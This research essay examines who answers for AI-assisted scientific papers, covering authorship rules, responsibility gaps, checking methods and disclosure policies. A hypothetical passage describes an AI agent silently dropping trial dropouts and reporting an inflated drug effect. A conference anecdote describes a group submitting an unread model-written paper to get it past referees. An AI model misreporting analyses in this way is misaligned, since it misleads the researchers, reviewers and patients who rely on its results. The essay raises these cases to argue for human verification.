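# Human responsibility for scientific research assisted by language models: disclosure, limits on data use and risks to society

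## Who answers for a scientific paper, and why an AI system cannot be an author

A scientific paper describes what researchers asked, what they did, what they found and how they interpret it. Journals publish papers, as do large annual conferences in computer science. Before accepting a paper, editors usually ask a few other specialists whether the work is sound, a process called peer review. The people named under the title are the authors. They receive the credit, which counts towards jobs, promotions and grants, and they are accountable for the work, which means they must explain and defend it and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

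Language models now do part of the work that goes into scientific papers. A language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text, code or analysis on request; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Most publishers refuse to list such a system as an author and hold the people on the author list responsible for whatever it produced. This rule matters more as scientists use the models more, and by late 2026 they use them a great deal.

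*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, found that nearly half of more than 600 surveyed scientists use some form of AI every day. It put the average time saved at almost seven hours a week. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports an Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers. Some 68% had used openly available chatbots for research, but 35% of those in the arts and humanities never use AI tools, compared with 15% in science, technology and medicine. Three-quarters of the respondents had used no agentic AI (systems that carry out a chain of tasks on their own) in the past year, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). In Russia, 85% of about 1,200 surveyed scientists use AI, according to Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей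 работе* (2026).

Surveys of AI use depend on what people admit to. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked instead for words that have become more frequent since language models appeared, and estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such traces by the end of 2025. These traces are evidence about wording and don't show who designed the study or ran the analysis. The best figures on the research itself come from mathematics. In *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami counted acknowledgements in preprints, the versions that researchers post online before peer review. The share acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Abrishami also found, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, that 17%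 of biology preprints acknowledged an LLM.

Scientists also use language models before a paper is written and once it is drafted. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that among 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, reading and writing made up over half of the average user's scientific messages, but 68% had also used it to develop research ideas. More than a quarter had used it to assess manuscripts, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. These scientists had signed up for the plan, so they are keener on AI than scientists at large.

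### One paper, from idea to decision

Suppose a university hospital tests a new blood-pressure drug with the manufacturer's money. Many medical journals would apply the Recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which divide the duties in some detail.

The researchers who think of the trial answer for its question and design. They should also decide at this point who the authors will be, a choice that ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* leaves to them, not the journal. Paying for the trial does not make the manufacturer an author. Under changes that ICMJE (2026) made in January, however, any research agreement with a sponsor should expressly provide for the authors' access to the data.

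All authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics and company staff write a paper together, at least one of the academics should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. A team that uses a source such as a genetic database may be handling controlled-access data, which is data about people that the holder releases only to approved researchers for an approved purpose. Researchers who use such data answer to the holder as well as to the journal.

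The authors are responsible for the analysis and writing. Each answers for their own part, should know which co-author answers for each of the other parts, and should have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' work. The same author answers for the statistical code or the discussion even if a model wrote it.

One person, the corresponding author, then submits the paper and deals with the journal. This author usually handles the paperwork (ethics approval, trial registration, conflicts of interest) and should stay reachable after publication to respond to critics. The paper should include a disclosure statement that lists which AI tools the authors used and for what. The editor may reject the paper at once, without a full assessment by reviewers (a desk rejection).

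Reviewers answer for the content of their reports and for keeping the manuscript confidential. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires those who have permission to use AI to make sure that its output is appropriate and valid. Conferences also have area chairs, who are senior reviewers overseeing the reviews of a set of papers and recommending decisions, and reciprocal reviewers, who are authors required to review other submissions as a condition of submitting a paper. Under the 2026 policies of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers bear the consequences of any falsehood a model puts into a review. These consequences can include desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers, and area chairs face the same consequences for the summaries they write.

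Editors answer for the decision on a paper. They also answer for any podcast or patient summary that the journal makes with AI, according to ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*. Disputes over who deserved authorship go to the institution where the researchers did the work, not to the editor. The institution also handles most suspicions of research misconduct, which official rules define as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

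Where AI is concerned, employers and funders have the least defined responsibilities in this chain. *Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI*, a 2025 community paper, holds that researchers, their institutions and funding bodies must all retain "full accountability" for the AI tools they use, but making them all fully accountable does not specify what a dean or a grant officer should do. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment*, a survey of 4,003 US researchers in late 2025, found that researchers spread responsibility for governing AI across many bodies, and warned that this may leave gaps.

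### Three meanings of "responsible"

Being responsible for a paper can mean having done the work, being liable to blame or penalty for it, or being able to explain and correct it. Usually the same people are responsible in all three senses, so nobody needed to distinguish the senses. Even without AI, though, different people can hold these responsibilities. For example, a hired medical writer may draft most of a paper and face no penalty when it proves wrong, and a laboratory head may be penalized for a figure that only a former student could explain.

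Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, carefully distinguish causing something from being to blame for it. In their example, a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop. We do not blame the child, who cannot yet act on moral principles, but we may well blame the parent, who had a duty to supervise. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an act only if that person caused it, is a moral agent, and had a relevant duty. An AI research agent can cause things to happen, but they argue that it is not a moral agent, because it neither understands moral duties as people do nor has any motive of its own to follow them. When such a tool fails, the sensible response is to repair or replace it rather than blame it.

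Explaining is a separate capacity, which Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, calls authorial warrant. It is a contributor's ability to understand, justify and defend the specific claims in their contribution. Whether an AI system has this ability is less clear. The bioethics editors who signed the *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* conceded that a model may be able to explain how an article was produced. *Authorship and ChatGPT*, a philosophical paper, argues that there is nobody to ask for an explanation, because the words came from estimated probabilities and nobody meant anything by them.

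The strongest reason for barring AI systems from authorship is liability, because it does not depend on how good the models are at science. A current system will explain its own code or proof at length, often usefully, but it cannot be held responsible for the work three years later. Resnik and colleagues note that updates and fine-tuning keep changing these systems, so it is hard even to say whether today's system is the one that did the analysis. A model also faces no consequences if its answer is wrong.

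### The four authorship criteria, and what a model fails

To count as an author under the ICMJE rules a person must meet all of these conditions:

1. A substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data. A model can meet this one, at least as far as doing the work goes. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, points out that AI systems already do jobs, such as raising objections to a draft argument and answering them, that would earn a human co-authorship in some fields.
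2. Drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content. Drafting is what language models do most readily.
3. Final approval of the version that the journal will publish. A model fails here. It can produce the words "I approve", but Resnik and colleagues argue that valid consent takes an autonomous moral agent who makes an informed choice in the light of its own values.
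4. Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part gets a proper investigation and an answer. A model fails here too, and this is ICMJE's stated reason for the ban: a chatbot cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

Better models would therefore still not qualify as authors. Resnik and colleagues leave open the possibility that some future system might become a moral agent, but they do not think this possibility gives AI systems rights now, just as an eight-year-old cannot vote now because she may vote as an adult.

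The same four conditions can also exclude a human. Somebody who typed one request, read the resulting paper and approved it has met the condition on approval and accepted liability, but has hardly made a substantial contribution. ICMJE says that general supervision of a research group does not qualify someone as an author, and it is hard to see why general supervision of software would. ICLR took a different approach for 2026. It requires a human author "for accountability" even when a model produced the entire piece of research, but does not specify how much that person must have done. Copyright law is similarly divided. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court refused to treat an AI system as the author of an image, whereas British law treats the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Moruzzi discusses both in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing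 Status of Authorship* (2026) and interprets the human-author rule as a stand-in for capacities such as intention and control over the result.

ICMJE's fuller treatment of AI is recent. ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on it to the Recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* opens with the reason for human checking, that AI can sound authoritative while being incorrect, incomplete or biased, and sets these principles:

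- Authors should not list or cite an AI system as an author.
- People are responsible for checking the accuracy of anything AI helped to make, for citing its proper sources and for ruling out plagiarism.
- Editors, reviewers and publishers should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors have explicitly agreed.
- Authors, reviewers and editors should all disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

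ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose AI use may in some circumstances count as misconduct. The ICMJE Recommendations apply only at journals that adopt them, and practice varies. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 panel of statistics and medical editors. One leading journal had no AI policy, while another asked authors to disclose the tool, the prompt and the model. The panel nonetheless agreed that AI cannot be an author and that the named authors are responsible for the whole paper.

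### The case for naming the machine

Levy does not dispute that AI systems cannot answer for a paper, but argues that many human authors cannot either. In a large medical trial, one person knows the statistics, another ran a single site, and often no one understands both the overall argument and how every part works. If authors must answer for the whole paper, much of the best science has no authors. A weaker reading of the accountability condition would require only a promise to see that somebody looks into problems, but then a research coordinator with no part in the science would meet it.

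Levy identifies three options. Journals could drop the accountability requirement, in which case AI systems may already qualify as authors. They could enforce it strictly and demote many people to a lesser grade of authorship. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would let current human authors remain while still excluding AI. Mirończuk adopts the last option, which seems the best because it fits how large teams work and gives a reason to exclude the model that does not also exclude the statistician. Each part of the paper, including any part the model did, would still need a human who can defend it.

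Others are concerned with keeping the scientific record honest. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that credit exists to record who or what contributed the ideas, so refusing to acknowledge by name a system that originated the decisive hypothesis could obscure how the discovery happened. *Project Rachel* (2025) recalls the older scandal of ghost authorship, in which a paper hid the fact that someone had done much of the work. *AICID* (2026) describes the problem as partly practical, because a submission written by an AI looks just like one written by a person, and databases have no field to distinguish them. It proposes a standard identifier for AI authors, linked to the human operator who deployed the system.

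*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes a credit–blame asymmetry in which people who use AI take full responsibility for the result, while the public gives the system part of the credit for its merits. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that without a structured record of who and what contributed, credit and money may become unfairly concentrated.

Almost none of this requires listing a model as an author. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* itself proposes a machine contribution statement that would identify the system and version and describe its role, while humans remain accountable. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also accepts the ban and suggests extending the contributor lists that many journals already print. Resnik and colleagues would allow a tracking identifier for each AI system, like the serial number on an electron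 microscope, so that others could trace a recurring error to its source. Such records can give a system full credit for what it did. The author list would still be needed to identify the people who answer for the paper, which a contribution statement cannot do.

Authorship is hard to settle when no human qualifies as an author. Resnik and colleagues argue that people should then do more, either by joining the work from the start or at least by auditing the data, reproducing an experiment or proposing another interpretation of the results. They admit that adding human labour late is "less than ideal". The requirement makes human involvement (how much of the contribution, supervision and checking came from people) a condition of publication, and it will look burdensome whenever the machine's result is already correct. An audience member asked the statistics editors who should get the credit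 when a powerful system produces correct and creative research. Two of them acknowledged that AI may one day contribute a major share of an intellectual product, and that current authorship rules do not provide for this.

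## When AI does most of the work: what a person must check in order to answer for it

Journals that bar AI systems from authorship make the named authors answer for everything a model did. Authors may be responsible for an analysis that they did not run and could not have written, and may be unable to tell whether it is right. Philosophers and engineers first discussed this problem before language models existed, in connection with machines that learn from experience, and much of what they worked out applies to research.

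### Responsibility without control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have alternatives to choose from. This principle determines who is responsible for most accidents with ordinary machines. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Operating instructions transfer control and responsibility from the maker to the user by telling the user what the device will do.

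Learning machines upset this arrangement because neither the maker nor the user can predict what the machine will do. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that learns which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to do so. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and wrote it correctly, but the vehicle's decision depended on what it had recorded on Mars. Nobody has enough control over the machine's action to be fairly blamed for it, a problem Matthias called the responsibility gap. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with the gap.

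Matthias dismissed the idea that an expert should check the machine's output and accept responsibility for it, which is what journals now ask of authors. In a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, he argued that hospitals would want the system precisely where they had no experienced pathologist, and that the machine would be unnecessary if an expert always had to accompany it.

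That objection is weaker for research than for rovers. The rover is in the hole before anyone can object, whereas authors can take as long as they need to check a paper before publishing it. Checking a result can also take far less work than finding it. If a model splits a large number into two factors, anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer, however long the search took. But suppose a model has labelled ten thousand interview transcripts by the speaker's mood. Authors who properly checked every label would save no work by using the model, and authors who check only a sample have to accept some errors they will never see. The gap is therefore wide in some kinds of research and almost absent in others, depending on how much work checking takes and who is able to do it.

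### The person nearest the machine

When a complex system fails, the blame tends to fall on whoever was operating it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared an operator who is blamed despite having little control over the system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers reported human error, but it later emerged that managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged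 pipe and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

A junior researcher can end up in a similar position. The laboratory head wants more papers and has bought an AI system to produce them. The system takes thousands of steps and returns a confidently worded one-page summary, and the researcher has to infer from it whether the analysis went well. The researcher's name is on the paper, so if the analysis went badly, the researcher is easier to hold responsible than the company that sold the system or the head who set the pace.

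The comparison is limited because the operators at Three Mile Island had to act within minutes. A scientist who could have asked a statistician and didn't bother is careless. Elish's idea fits best where the person who signs has no power to delay the paper or refuse to sign.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to specify when human control over a machine is more than nominal. They were writing in 2018 about autonomous weapons, and proposed two conditions, which Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains in detail:

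- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. "Reasons" here covers goals, plans, norms and values, and "system" covers the people and institutions around the machine as well as the machine.
- **Tracing.** At least one person must be able to understand what the system can do, and must appreciate their own moral responsibility for how it behaves.

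Kozlovski stresses that arbitrarily designating a responsible person does not satisfy tracing. The person needs suitable training, and the system must make it technically possible for them to act on their responsibility.

Suppose an AI agent analyzes the blood-pressure trial discussed earlier, and the physician who leads the trial signs the paper. The trial gave 100 patients the drug and 100 a placebo. Twenty patients in the drug group stopped taking it because it made them dizzy, and their blood pressure did not fall. Blood pressure fell by an average of 10 points in the other 80 and 4 points in the placebo group. The trial's plan requires the analyst to count all patients in their assigned groups. Counted that way, the average fall in the drug group was 8 points, so the drug's effect is 4 points. But the agent discards the 20 patients who stopped as incomplete records and reports an effect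 of 6 points.

The analysis fails the tracking condition because the agent's code, although every line of it ran, did not respond to the relevant reasons. These include the plan and the interest behind it, which is that of future patients in learning that a fifth of those who tried the drug could not tolerate it. Getting the right number would not have been enough to meet the condition, because a system can be right by luck, as when a well-known image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. To meet the condition, the output would have to change if the facts were different.

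The physician's team can test this by giving the agent invented data that contain a known effect and some patients who drop out, then checking whether it recovers the effect. They can also alter the plan and see whether the code changes to match. Shuffling the records of who took the drug, a common test that should make the effect vanish, would reveal nothing here because the agent would still discard the dropouts and find no effect.

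The team must find someone who can do the tracing. The physician knows the patients but cannot read the code, and the vendor's engineers know the model but have never seen the trial. The hospital's statistician could follow both the plan and the code, given the raw data, a week and the authority to delay the submission. The condition is met if the statistician has all of these and is an author, but not if the physician alone signs, even in good faith.

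Kozlovski discusses a similar problem in hiring. A personnel manager rejects a Black woman on the advice of an accredited system whose workings the manager cannot see, and the system turns out to be biased against Black women. Some philosophers argue that the manager had no way to know this and so is not to blame. The physician has a weaker excuse than the manager. Drunk drivers are responsible for their crashes because they chose to drink, even if they could no longer control the car. In the same way, a physician who commissions an analysis that nobody on the team can check is responsible for that choice, and so for the errors that follow from it. The team should ask who will check the analysis when they plan the study.

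Some uses of a model call for less care. Mirończuk separates routine delegation, such as formatting and language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which a researcher relies on a model's output to decide what to claim or how to support it. The same task can be either kind: having a model gather references is routine if the author assesses each one, but cognitive if the author lets the model's selection determine which sources count. Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation but asks for a check suited to the task, and holds that designing the work and approving the final text are not enough. The person who checks does not need to be able to produce the result from scratch. If they did, no one could answer for a proof they could not have found themselves.

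### What each kind of check establishes

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms without a gap | Whether the formal statement means what the authors meant |
| Rerunning the code | The reported numbers come from this code and these data | Whether the code performs the right analysis, and whether the data are sound |
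| Independent replication | Other people, using their own code or new data, get the same result | Errors that both teams share, for instance because they used the same model |
| Reading line by line | A competent person followed each step and found no fault | Anything the reader skipped or was not equipped to notice |
| Logs of prompts and outputs | What people asked for and what the model did | Whether any step was right, and whether anyone has read the log |

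In the blood-pressure trial, rerunning the code would produce the same wrong answer, 6. A second statistician working from the raw data and the plan would get 4, and the discrepancy would prompt a search for the twenty missing patients. But if the second statistician gave the job to the same model, it might well discard those patients again. The log would record the deletion among thousands of other steps. Reading the code would also expose it, if the reader had the plan.

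Computer-checked proof offers the most certainty, but only in mathematics and some kinds of software. Authors write their definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians now use most with AI. It checks a proof the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and however long it is.

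A person checking a Lean proof can skip the proof itself but still has to read the definitions and compare the formal statement with the paper's claim, word by word. For example, a theorem about the speed of an algorithm could formally define "one step" to include multiplying two enormous tables of numbers. Lean would accept a valid proof, but the theorem would be worthless because a real computer needs a vast number of steps for that operation. Skipping the proof saves a great deal of work when it is long, and this largely answers Matthias's footnote. However, a proof assistant cannot confirm empirical facts, such as whether the patients in a trial took their pills.

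### The 3SUM paper: who vouched for what

The most instructive case so far is an October 2026 result in theoretical computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers, so a list ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many steps. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about $n^3$ steps for a network of $n$ points.

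Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and most specialists believed that nobody could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that bases the belief about 3SUM only on many failed attempts and the writer's own opinion.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved this belief by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, and enormous constant factors would outweigh even that saving. The result matters because many other conclusions in the field depended on the old belief. It also shows a weakness in the common practice of checking a claim by asking whether it sounds plausible to experts, because this claim was correct but did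 not sound plausible to them.

The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers, one with $N$ rows and $D$ columns and the other with $D$ rows and $N$ columns, where $D$ is far smaller than $N$. It computes only the wanted entries of the product. Fast multiplication methods repeatedly break a large product into smaller ones, which creates a tree with single multiplications as its leaves. The new method follows only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. This would not work well with most known schemes, but in one that Coppersmith published in 1982, many wanted entries share the same leaves. A set of $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ wanted entries needs only about $N^2/D^{1/18}$ leaves, which is fewer than the $N^2$ entries in the full product.

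Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into problems of this kind. They did so to argue that these other problems must be hard. When one of these other problems turned out to be easier than expected, the same conversions yielded faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had set an internal research version to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it found this algorithm instead, after writing 16 million tokens (fragments of words) with no human input. In September, Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two academics under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude. The proof they received gave only a randomized algorithm and omitted many citations. The academics removed the need for randomness, replaced one of the proof's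 conversions with known ones, and derived a version that answers queries about single entries. They used Claude to help with writing, figures and checking details.

Several parties therefore stand behind the paper, each for something different:

- Lean certifies the main theorems on 3SUM, APSP and a related triangle problem for whole numbers, along with every earlier result on which they depend. An internal Anthropic model wrote this formal version after the paper was complete.
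- Alman and Vassilevska Williams take full responsibility for the paper. Readers depend on them for the parts that are not on the list of certified theorems, such as the algorithms for real numbers and the version that answers single queries.
- Anthropic vouches for the story of the discovery. The academics came in afterwards, so the statement that the model worked without human input rests on the company's word.

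The two authors did not find the proof, but they were unusually well placed to answer for it. They are specialists in both of the areas it combines, and had tried similar approaches with other multiplication schemes without success. They also describe the method's limits in their paper, which is good evidence that they understood the argument. They list problems that the method does not speed up, and explain why the thin side of the tables cannot be much wider.

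A second result from the same month had much less human backing. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the worst cases need time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model refuted it, again without human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

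Lean has checked this proof as well, so a reader can be as confident that the theorem is true as with 3SUM. But Anthropic is the only listed contributor, and Hexagon, the website that hosts the paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts". A reader who wants to know why the theorem is true can write to the company, but no named person has undertaken to explain the whole proof. That matters little to someone who only needs to use the theorem but a good deal to a student who wants to learn from it, so whether it is acceptable depends on what a paper is for.

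### The AI Scientist and Agents4Science

In early 2025, about a year and a half before these proofs, the Tokyo company Sakana AI ran a more modest experiment. It submitted three papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference, with ideas, experiments and text all produced by its AI Scientist system. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organizers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough to make acceptance likely. Sakana then withdrew it, as arranged beforehand.

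The company's staff did less than authors normally would, but they chose the workshop's topic for the system and picked the three papers from a larger number. When they examined the papers, they found mistakes, including a standard type of neural network credited to the wrong source, and judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. The reviewers had judged only that the paper looked sound and interesting enough for a workshop, where standards are lower. Because the paper was withdrawn, nobody ever had to defend its findings. *Nature* published the team's account of the system in 2026, and its human authors do answer for what they wrote.

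Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 led from Stanford, reversed the usual authorship rule by requiring an AI system as first author and allowing people only as co-authors. It received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. Models wrote the first reviews, and human experts then judged the leading papers. Authors filled in a checklist on how much of the hypothesis, design, analysis and writing came from people.

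The checklist recorded human involvement but could not show whether people had checked the right things. In one paper, on towing fees in San Francisco, the model kept giving the wrong date for a change in the city's rules, and a human co-author caught the error by checking the original source. Rerunning the analysis would not have revealed the error, because the code would have run normally with the wrong date.

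### Do people notice the errors?

Any rule that relies on human checking works only if the people checking notice the errors. Experiments give reason to doubt that they will, though the best controlled ones were not about scientific research.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business case in which the spreadsheet suggested one answer and the interview notes, read carefully, pointed to another. About 84% of those working without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and training in how to use it. Current models are far better than GPT-4, but the result is still worrying because many consultants accepted a persuasive wrong answer to a problem that most of their colleagues solved unaided.

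Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a randomized trial with doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT advice with errors deliberately planted in some cases. These doctors made the right diagnosis about 73% of the time, compared with about 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. A general warning that models make mistakes evidently did not protect the doctors enough.

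For research papers the evidence is less systematic. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes serving on the committee that selects papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. Of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of these were easy to spot. One of the others received positive scores from experts who had read the first few polished pages and had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. The conference's rules guarantee only that reviewers will read the abstract, the references and the first ten pages. One person's experience cannot show how often reviewers miss such problems, but it does suggest that they miss them in the later pages. Reviewers have long treated a well-written opening as a sign of careful work, but a model can now write one even when nobody has done that work.

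Authors can make the same mistake about their own papers. Mirończuk repeats other scholars' warning about "illusions of understanding", in which researchers who use AI believe they understand more than they do. A clear explanation from a model can easily create this illusion. As a practical test, Mirończuk asks whether the contributor can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim. The test takes an afternoon, and a colleague can run it by asking questions.

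### Is it enough to sign?

There is a serious case for letting authors decide how to check their work. Journals cannot watch people work, but they can penalize those whose papers turn out to be wrong. If the penalty is heavy enough, authors will check the work, find a co-author who can, or not submit the paper, and no committee has to define adequate checking for every field. A fixed list of required checks would also soon be out of date because the models change so fast. The law in many countries takes this approach to defective goods, holding manufacturers liable even if they were not careless.

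The argument depends on errors being found and on authors having something to lose. Neither condition was met for one group at SODA. After receiving reviews of its paper, the group replied that a model had written all of it and that no one in the group had read it. The group was testing whether such papers could get past human referees, and planned to use the reviews to train its system. Kretschmer adds that authors who broke the conference's rules on AI rarely faced discipline.

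Penalties do little to help honest authors who are unable to check the work. A manufacturer that is liable for its products can redesign them, or buy insurance and raise prices, but a doctoral student using a language model can do none of these things. The threat of punishment also doesn't give the student the statistical knowledge needed to check the analysis. It may persuade some students not to submit, which would be useful, but those under pressure to publish will sign anyway and take the blame for errors they had little ability to prevent.

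Readers have to decide now whether to rely on a paper. They can see from the signature whom to ask, but not whether the author spent a month on the proof or never opened the file. If the result is wrong, a penalty three years later comes too late for a patient whose doctor believed it.

A signature is more useful when it comes with a statement of who checked what. The note at the end of the 3SUM paper does this in about a page, identifying the theorems that Lean certified and separating the model's work from the authors'. The physician in the blood-pressure trial could do it in one sentence, saying that a named statistician had repeated the main analysis from the raw data, following the plan, without the agent's code. For that sentence to be true, the team would have had to repeat the analysis, and would have found the twenty patients. Authors who cannot write such a statement can still look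 for a colleague who is able to check the result. If they find no one, they can publish it as Anthropic published the 3-SAT proof, with a label that states how far humans understand it.

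## What authors must disclose about their use of AI

Few rules require a disclosure as useful as the note at the end of the 3SUM paper. Most require only a disclosure statement. Heaton reports that 74% of researchers in the Oxford University Press survey were unsure what AI use they should disclose. Only 36% kept a record of their AI use as they worked, and the rest would struggle to write a detailed statement months later, even if a journal asked for one.

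A disclosure rule specifies which uses of AI authors must disclose, what details they must give, where the statement goes, who reads it, and what happens if authors leave it out. Publishers agree that authors should disclose AI use, but they differ on most of these points.

### Which uses authors must disclose

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists whose rules many of the field's conferences follow, has recently changed its disclosure policy. ACM used to ask authors to disclose any content that a generative tool had created, and to include a disclosure if they were in doubt. Its sample sentence for the acknowledgements stated that ChatGPT had generated sections of the work, including text, tables, code, data and citations. That sentence did not distinguish between a paper in which ChatGPT had written one caption and a paper in which it had made up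 the data set.

By June 2026 ACM had replaced this rule with one that treats AI use in research differently from AI use in writing. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, written for a conference on computing education, reproduces the new text. Authors must give a detailed description in the methods section of any AI use that bears directly on the paper's conclusions, including study design, data collection, coding, analysis and figures. They no longer have to disclose AI help with writing.

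*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a future co-chair of an ACM conference, supports the change and would also drop special disclosure of AI in research. The post argues that a sentence such as "We used ChatGPT to improve the writing" is nearly worthless, because the model may have removed typos or invented a citation. It adds that authors often cannot know whether they used AI, since code editors, spreadsheets and search engines now contain it. The first argument is a reason to write better statements, not to abolish them. The second is harder to answer, and it favours rules that list particular tasks over rules that cover "any use of AI". The post ends by disclosing that a model wrote most of it in about an hour, from a long prompt and attached papers.

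The division between research and writing is also less clear than ACM's rule suggests. Drafting a paper's discussion section with a model may involve using it to interpret the results, which an author could honestly regard as help with writing. Other publishers avoid this problem by basing disclosure on how much the tool changed. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) explains that Elsevier exempts basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation but asks authors to declare substantive changes to sentence structure, organization or content. According to Yan and colleagues, Wiley's rule covers AI that substantially edits, develops or translates any part of a manuscript. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) apply to "substantial" use, such as reviewing the literature, developing hypotheses and interpreting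 data.

Brazil has taken the broadest approach. In March 2026, its national research council, CNPq, adopted a policy that requires researchers it supports to declare every use of generative AI at any phase of their research, naming the tool and its purpose (Xexéo, 2026, *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*).

| Rule | Uses to disclose | Details to give | Where the statement goes |
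|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE (medical journals) | AI used to produce the submitted work | Which tool, how and for what purpose | Cover letter, and the relevant section of the paper |
| Elsevier | Substantive changes to the text; AI-made images; research uses | Tool, purpose and extent of the authors' oversight; for research uses, enough to reproduce them | Separate declaration; image captions; Methods |
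| Wiley | Substantial editing, development or translation | A transparent description of the use | Methods, a disclosure section or Acknowledgements |
| ACM since 2026 | Research uses that bear on the conclusions | The specific uses, in detail | Methods |
| European Commission (not binding) | Substantial uses, but not basic editorial help | Name, version and date of the tool, and how it affected the research; prompts and outputs where relevant | Methods or its equivalent |

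Whether authors must disclose a use of AI depends on where they publish. A researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has a model translate it must disclose this at a Wiley journal but not under ACM's rule for writing. ACM's conferences can require more than ACM itself does. FAccT, its conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, banned text written by language models in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that authors may use such text in 2027 but must disclose substantive uses, which include generating ideas.

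The rules also change quickly. *JAMA*'s medical publisher revised its rules in August 2026, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), and *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) appeared on 2 December. An author who follows the rules in force at the start of a project may be breaking them by the time the paper is ready.

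### How much detail, and for whom

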